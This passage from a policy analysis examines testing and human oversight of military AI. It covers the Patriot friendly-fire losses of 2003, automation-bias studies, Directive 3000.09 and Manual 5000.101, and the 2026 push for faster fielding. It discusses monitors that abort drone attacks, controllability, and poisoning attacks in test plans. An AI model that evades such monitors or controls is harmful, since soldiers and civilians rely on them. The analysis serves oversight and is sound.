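During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. Patriot used written rules to classify objects on its radar. The Tornado fitted the rule for missiles that home in on radars, and Patriot classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Tornado also gave no valid response to the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. A British inquiry concluded that the rule for radar-homing missiles was too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

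Patriot operators could hold fire. But the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, found in 2005 that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew has seconds to respond. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

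Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is a low rate, but two of the 11 objects (18 per cent) that Patriot shot at in these cases were friendly. The system used no machine learning and engineers could read its rules, so opacity cannot explain these deaths. The rules did not fit the operating conditions, and the crews had too little time and independent information to notice.

#### Experiments on automation bias

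Automation bias also appears in controlled experiments. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task with reliable instruments. Some also had an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments showed to be wrong, students with the aid followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

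Students doing a simulated task may behave differently from trained crews in real danger, and experience does seem to matter. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least knowledge tended to distrust it. A short introductory course could therefore make operators more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

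#### Operators using language models

Kane and Chaudhry warn that language models may make users defer more, because they present coordinates and ranked targets in fluent language. They cite HalluLens, a 2025 test in which frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, and the test did not measure how often users believed the answers.

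Evidence about users comes mostly from outside the armed forces. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, a language model's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into its advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. They caught some of the errors, but others misled them despite their training. An officer checking a long target list would probably have less time per item than the doctors did.

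### When a team does better than either alone

Supporters of human supervision reply that these failures come from badly designed teams. A person and a machine can do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes. *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang et al., 2016) combined a program's assessments of tissue slides with a pathologist's. The program was less accurate than the pathologist, but combining the two cut the pathologist's error rate by about 85 per cent. Auto GCAS is an example from combat aviation. It flies far less well than the pilot, but it keeps working if the pilot passes out.

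Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that teams of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the human was better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text. Checking targets is a decision, so these findings give some reason for concern about relying on human supervision for it.

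The earlier drone example shows how a team can lose its advantage. An operator who corrected four out of five wrong labels cut the error rate from 6 to 1.2 per cent, but only by never changing a correct label. If the operator wrongly changes 2 per cent of the correct labels, this adds about 19 errors per 1,000 vehicles and raises the error rate to 3.1 per cent. If the operator also accepts 65 per cent of the wrong labels, as the students did with wrong advice, the error rate rises to 5.8 per cent, barely below the recogniser's 6 per cent on its own.

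Workload makes this worse. An operator who needs ten seconds to check a vehicle can check six a minute. If 20 drones each report one vehicle a minute, 14 of the 20 vehicles will get a rushed check or none.

Porter and colleagues recommend that the Department test whether users' trust matches what a system can do, and that testers borrow methods from research on human teams and from sports statistics. The Department's guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that its measures for human-machine teams are not yet mature. In the meantime, testers could plant known errors in an exercise and count how many the operators catch, and how many correct labels they change. They would need to repeat this with tired crews and realistic numbers of drones.

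For the jammed drone, the operator has to make decisions before the link fails. The operator could choose a particular vehicle while the video is clear, or draw a small area and confirm that it contains no civilians. A monitor could then enforce that choice by cancelling the attack if the drone leaves the area, loses track of the vehicle or takes longer than expected. If the drone has to find a new vehicle by itself, the operator cannot check which one it picks.

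## How much evidence is enough when speed also matters

Monitors and human supervisors can limit the harm an unreliable recogniser does, but someone in the Department still has to decide when the drone is ready. Longer testing gives that person better evidence but leaves the unit to fight without the drone in the meantime. Written rules govern part of that decision, and since January 2026 the Department's leaders have pressed for faster decisions.

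### What the rules require

#### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The main rule on armed autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its latest public text (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Developers must test such a weapon in realistic conditions, and test it again if machine learning or anything else changes how it operates.

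According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, three senior officials must approve the weapon before development and three before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but cannot waive the legal review.

For the example drone, the requirements depend on what it does after jamming starts:

- If it carries no weapon and only logs the positions of vehicles, the directive does not apply.
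- If it attacks a tank that an operator chose before the link failed, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Its design must prevent it from choosing a new target while out of contact.
- If it searches for a tank by itself and attacks, it is an autonomous weapon and needs the full review.

The same aircraft could do all of these, so a drone that needed no senior review might need it after a software update.

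According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early laboratory work. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has also used armed drones, and urged the Department to limit waivers and make its reviews transparent. The Department has said little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

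On 5 June 2026 the President ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed it in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules in force.

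Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, describes a provision that would require the Secretary to notify Congress within 30 days after the Department grants any waiver of the directive, giving the reasons and expected duration.

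A House committee's version of the 2027 authorization bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive covers weapons, but software like Maven produces lists of targets for people to strike. Under the present definition of a weapon system, a small armed drone may need more senior approval than a program that proposes a thousand targets a day. CSIS argues that the Department should treat the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

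#### Manual 5000.101 on operational testing

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must keep a dataset that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike those used in training. The program manager must get the testers access to the training data and the model's technical details. Red teams often lack such access, and this requirement would fix that if the program writes it into the contract.

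Testers must also examine the AI model as part of the complete system, including its users, and their tests must include attacks such as data poisoning. Testing the model separately is optional. The manual sets no number of trials or acceptable error rate. Instead, a risk assessment for each program determines the scope of testing.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, which suits the drone's recogniser. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The exclusions apply to the chatbots on GenAI.mil, the language model inside Maven, and controllers like those that learned to dogfight on the X-62A. The binding procedures therefore do not yet cover some of the AI that the Department is most eager to use more widely.

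#### Binding rules and advice

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the Department's test policies require particular actions, while its test guidance is generally optional. The two developmental-test guidebooks of 2025, one for AI-enabled systems and one for autonomous systems, are guidance. They warn that a learned component may fail under conditions that fall between those tested. This is good advice, but program managers don't have to act on it.

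| Rule | What it covers | Force | Who can allow an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law on operational testing | Major weapon programs | Law | Only those whom the law permits |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Binding policy | Deputy secretary, for the senior review |
| Manual 5000.101 | Operational tests, mainly of supervised learning | Binding policy | Operational test director, for programs on the oversight list |
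| 2025 guidebooks | Developmental tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | Advice | Nobody needs to |

The law requires the operational test director to approve the test plans of every major program. A cheap drone program may not count as major, even if the Department buys thousands of the drones. Testing would then depend mostly on internal policy, which the Department can change.

### The orders to move faster

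The Department of War memorandum of January 2026, which Secretary Hegseth signed, left these rules in place but told officials to treat delay as the greater danger. Its main orders on testing and approval were:

- The AI office must arrange for commercial suppliers' latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must make this a primary criterion when choosing models.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers", including those in testing and certification, authorization to operate, contracting and hiring.
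- A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war".

The 30-day rule applies to frontier models, so it mainly affects offices and headquarters, but it is still useful to consider how much testing 30 days would allow. A drone team making 30 flights a day could complete 900 in that time, enough to show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability with the same confidence would take 2,995 flights, or 100 days.

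It is unclear whether the board can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The review is internal policy and the memorandum makes no exception for weapons, but the directive reserves that waiver for the deputy secretary, who outranks the board's chief. The memorandum also does not require the board to publish what it waives.

The board belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees developmental testing and, since August 2025, the AI office. The same official therefore has to speed up AI adoption, remove obstacles to it, and supervise testers whose findings may be among those obstacles. This makes the independence of the operational test director, who has a separate legal role, more important.

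The memorandum's measures of speed, usage and mission effect do not count faults or near misses. A project leader who fields a faulty model early and later withdraws it could therefore score better on speed than one who finds the fault before fielding it.

#### The assurance clause of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also calls for faster adoption, but makes assurance one of its four pillars. Agencies must rigorously test the AI they adopt and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That describes its emphasis well, but dropping testing altogether would violate the President's order.

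The clause is demanding if officials take its definitions literally. A system is robust if it maintains a level of performance even outside its intended operating conditions. It is controllable if someone can monitor it and correct it as needed. A jammed drone that searches for its own targets is not controllable in any ordinary sense, because nobody can monitor it. Its makers could argue that an on-board monitor provides the control, but such a monitor is much better at checking a boundary than at checking whether a vehicle is a tank.

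The memorandum sets no numerical standard for any of these properties, and no one can enforce it in court. It gave the Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods and a joint assurance strategy. Neither appears to be public, though some of the test methods may be classified.

### Testing the case for speed

Hegseth's memorandum states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", a term that could cover both a chatbot that writes clumsy letters and a drone that attacks an ambulance. The argument depends on three claims, each more convincing for some systems than for others: that delay causes deaths, that people learn faster from using a system in the field than from testing it, and that engineers can fix faults quickly.

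#### Delay costs lives

Waiting for a perfect system can put soldiers at risk. If a unit's hand-flown drones keep failing near Russian-style jammers, its soldiers may have to get closer to the enemy to do the same job. The risks of using imperfect target-recognition software should therefore be compared with the risks those soldiers already take. Even well-meaning officials may be too cautious about approving a weapon, because the casualties it causes are much easier to see than those it might have prevented.

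The case for speed is particularly strong in defence against drones. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on an attempt in November to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. A base without such a weapon is exposed every day it waits. The weapon's usual target has nobody on board, though a mistake could still bring down a friendly aircraft. The 2023 directive already allows for the need for speed by exempting supervised weapons from the senior review when they defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast for people to handle.

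Delaying a tool for office work mostly wastes staff time, but the total can be large. If a tool saved half a million users ten minutes a day, a 30-day delay would waste 2.5 million working hours. Users can check a draft before sending it, so the Department has little reason to spend months testing whether a chatbot can shorten a memo.

Delaying a weapon leads to deaths only if the weapon works, and testing is meant to find out whether it does. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft with a system built for speed, and that speed contributed to the deaths.

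#### Use in the field teaches faster than tests

Large numbers of users can find rare faults that a test team would miss. Suppose a chatbot makes a particular serious mistake once in 10,000 requests. Testers who try 1,000 requests have less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. Half a million users making one request each per day would see it about 50 times a day. The memorandum's aim of gathering feedback "within days not years" makes good sense for faults of this kind.

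Developers can also learn some things about a weapon only in war. Excalibur passed its jamming test in Arizona in 2014, and another year of testing on the same range might have revealed nothing about the jammers Russia would use in Ukraine. Giving an early version to a few soldiers can show developers what to test next.

But users have to notice the mistakes, and someone has to collect their reports. In a separate audit of AI purchasing, officials at four agencies, including the Department, told GAO that their policies did not require them to collect lessons learned. The audit was about contracts rather than combat, but it shows that an organisation can use a technology widely and learn little from it.

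A jammed drone may be lost along with its recordings, and the enemy also learns from each flight. Early, small-scale use therefore makes most sense where crews can recover the recordings and the enemy cannot study the drone.

#### Engineers can fix faults quickly

If a new model for office work performs badly, its operators can switch everyone back to the previous one within minutes. They can also correct most bad drafts, unless someone has already acted on them.

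The approvals that delay new systems also delay repairs. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that fixes for known faults sat unused while civilians died, and this account is one of the best arguments for speed. Faster authorization would improve safety in such a case, and a reviewer who opposed it out of caution would be mistaken.

A software fix cannot undo a drone attack, and it may take weeks to reach every forward unit. An engineer who can retrain the recogniser overnight still needs time to check that it recognises ambulances as well as it did before.

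#### Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of a fault

A simple calculation brings these claims together. Suppose a test takes t days, and each day of waiting costs b. There is a probability q that the system has a serious fault, and the test would find that fault with probability c. Without the test, the fault would do harm h each day for r days, until someone noticed and stopped it. Fielding the system without the test is better if

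b × t > q × c × h × r

In these invented examples, q is 20 per cent and c is 80 per cent:

| System | Cost of waiting | Harm the test would prevent on average |
|---|---|---|
| Office tool that saves 1,000 hours a day; 30-day test; fault wastes 2,000 hours a day for 5 days | 30,000 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Drone whose absence costs one life every 20 days; 10-day test; fault kills one person every 2 days for 60 days | 0.5 deaths | 4.8 deaths |
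| The same drone, with the fault noticed after 5 days | 0.5 deaths | 0.4 deaths |

The department should release the office tool immediately. Whether it should also release the drone immediately depends on how soon someone would notice the fault. A commander who wants to skip a test should therefore first show how operators would detect mistakes. This is hardest to show for a drone that attacks while out of contact.

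The table leaves out wider consequences. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the Department in June that an incident could lead another country to restrict American bases or overflights. He thought this gave adversaries a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems". A recogniser with a known weakness could then do more damage than one would expect from the number of its mistakes. He also questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study how a new directive would affect the risk of friendly fire.

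### What critics say about testing and trust

GAO found that an unrealistic plan was frequently the underlying cause of delays in weapon programs, though the programs often blamed problems that emerged in testing. It disputes that testing itself slows programs, and called it "the canary in the coal mine". The F-35's TR-3 upgrade is an example, since flight tests revealed that its software started up unreliably but did not cause the problem.

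Earlier efforts to speed up acquisition have also disappointed. In 2019 GAO found that major programs were expected to take an average of 10 years to deliver a first capability. The Department rewrote its acquisition policy in January 2020 to emphasise speed, yet the average had risen to about 12 years by June 2025. The two groups of programs were not identical, so the figures do not show that the new policy failed, but they suggest that cutting approvals will not be enough if designs are late.

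GAO wants programs to involve testers when they first plan a system, test in repeated short cycles, and ask users for feedback throughout. It also recommends digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a physical system. GAO found some of these practices in the Department's policies for software and urgent purchases, but they were largely missing from the policies that govern most weapon spending. The Department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

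Douglas Schmidt, then the operational test director, took a similar approach when he approved Manual 5000.101 in December 2024. The manual requires testers to keep pace with the AI model's development and to automate as much testing as possible. This approach aims to produce results faster by starting tests earlier rather than by testing less. It requires more testers and better equipment at the start, which is difficult for an office that is losing staff.

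Wide adoption, which Kane and Chaudhry consider more important than being first, also depends on trust. Getting a system to many units quickly is of little use if soldiers then don't use it. The Department used the same reasoning in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. According to GAO's summary of the plan, trust would overcome users' hesitation and so speed up adoption.

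People may well not use a system they distrust, which is why the developers of Auto GCAS worked hard to avoid false recoveries that would lead pilots to switch it off. An infantry unit would have a stronger reason to leave its drones on the ground if one had attacked a friendly vehicle.

But people also use systems without good evidence that they are reliable. The Patriot crews relied on rules that did not fit the war they were in, and GenAI.mil gained well over a million users with little public evidence about the quality of its answers. An officer who passes on a wrong summary may never learn of the mistake, whereas a pilot feels a bad manoeuvre immediately. Unreliable systems can lose their users, as the critics say, but the Department should not count on users to reject every unsafe system.

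### Who is left to do the testing

In May 2025 the Secretary told the operational test office to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to lay off civilian staff. His order allowed the office 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. This reduced the number of independent people who can question a test plan or notice that a report leaves out failures. It did not halve the number of test flights, because the armed services' own test organisations carry out most of the work.

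A memorandum in November 2025 went further, ordering the Department to reduce test oversight, streamline test requirements and modernise test facilities. GAO had already sent its draft report to the Department and did not assess the memorandum's effects. Better facilities could let a smaller staff do more, but a new test range does not provide the skills that AI testing needs, such as checking whether two sets of images are independent.

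The office responsible for trustworthy AI is also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during the current reorganization. Twenty-nine of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials in four parts of the Department said collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap.

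GAO also asked ten parts of the Department about one AI use case each. The examples included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
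| Had the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Did the system's requirements match any of the Department's Responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

Ten cases out of at least 378 cannot show how common these gaps are. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so the January 2026 strategy did not cause them. But the pattern is worrying, because offices found it easier to set up oversight bodies than to say what the risks were or who would watch for them.

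Some obstacles were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, quotes a Marine Corps response that the Department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems. The Air Force complained that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models' data or design. More staff would not solve the Air Force's problem unless contracts also gave them access to that information.

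The Department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing problem, but neither has a completion date. The President's June memorandum also called for plans for an AI test range, subject to funding from Congress. Such a range could help, but it would need people to run it and interpret the results.

### Testing in proportion to consequence

Supporters and critics of speed agree that a chatbot should not need as much evidence as a weapon. Manual 5000.101 already tells testers to adjust the scope of their work to the risk. For the systems in this reference, that might look like this:

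| Use | Can someone undo a mistake? | Evidence needed before use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | Usually, before anyone acts on it | A short trial and an easy way to report errors |
| Marking vehicles for an analyst | Yes, if the analyst has time to check | Error rates for each kind of terrain and weather |
| Ranking targets for a strike | Only until the strike | Trials with planted errors and realistic workloads |
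| Attacking a vehicle that a person chose | No | Flights under jamming, and proof that the drone cannot switch targets |
| Finding and attacking a vehicle alone | No | The same flights, plus separate error rates for civilian and friendly vehicles and independent attempts to fool the recogniser |

This approach would free testers from low-risk work, so it could make the Department both faster and safer. The last category would still be hard, because flight tests cannot in practice show a one-in-a-million error rate. Someone would have to accept a higher risk, restrict where the drone may fly, or keep a person choosing the targets.

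Program offices may rate their own systems too low if a lower rating means less testing. Four of the ten offices in GAO's survey had not identified any operational risks, which would be a poor basis for deciding that a system needs little evidence. A reviewer from outside the program should therefore be able to raise the rating.

A system also needs a new rating each time its use changes, even when the software is the same. If testers had rated Maven only once, when it searched drone footage, they would not have tested it for producing target lists.

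Even a low error rate can matter when a tool is used very widely. If half a million people each receive ten answers a day and 1 per cent are wrong, that makes 50,000 wrong answers a day. If only one in 100,000 of those wrong answers affected a military operation, that would still happen about every two days. Releasing such a tool quickly is reasonable, but the Department would need a way to find those few cases.

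### Testing after fielding

Continuous testing spreads the work over a system's life. Under Manual 5000.101, a program must plan how to monitor its system after fielding and state in advance what would trigger another test. Testers must help detect changes in the incoming data and support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode. If programs follow these instructions, they can field a system with less evidence at first and still learn about problems before they spread.

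A unit could check the drone recogniser's labels on ordinary flights, while the link works. Suppose the recogniser normally makes a mistake on 1 per cent of flights, and the unit asks for a new test if three or more flights in any group of 50 have mistakes. A sound recogniser would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of triggering a new test in a group of 50 flights. If a new kind of camouflage raised the error rate to 10 per cent, that chance would rise to 89 per cent. At ten flights a day, the unit would usually detect the problem within a week.

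Releasing an update in stages would reduce the damage done before a fault is found. If a faulty update caused a mistake on 5 per cent of flights, 1,000 drones flying once each would make about 50 mistakes on the first day. A trial of 100 flights would produce about five, and would have more than a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one. The trial drones could carry cameras but no weapons, so none of the mistakes would kill anyone.

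Staged release also partly addresses the complaint that testing delays systems for the units that need them most. The first units get the system within days, while the others wait for evidence from real use. Commanders have to accept that some units will temporarily have an older version, and staged release works badly when an enemy's countermeasure has made that version useless everywhere.

Drones are hardest to monitor when they are jammed and operating most independently, because flights with a working connection reveal little about jammed ones. If 15 of 20 jammed drones disappear, the unit cannot count them as successful attacks or calculate an error rate from the five that came back. The monitoring plan therefore has to state what the unit will do when data stop arriving. For example, it could send the drones only against targets that a person has already chosen until a new test is complete.
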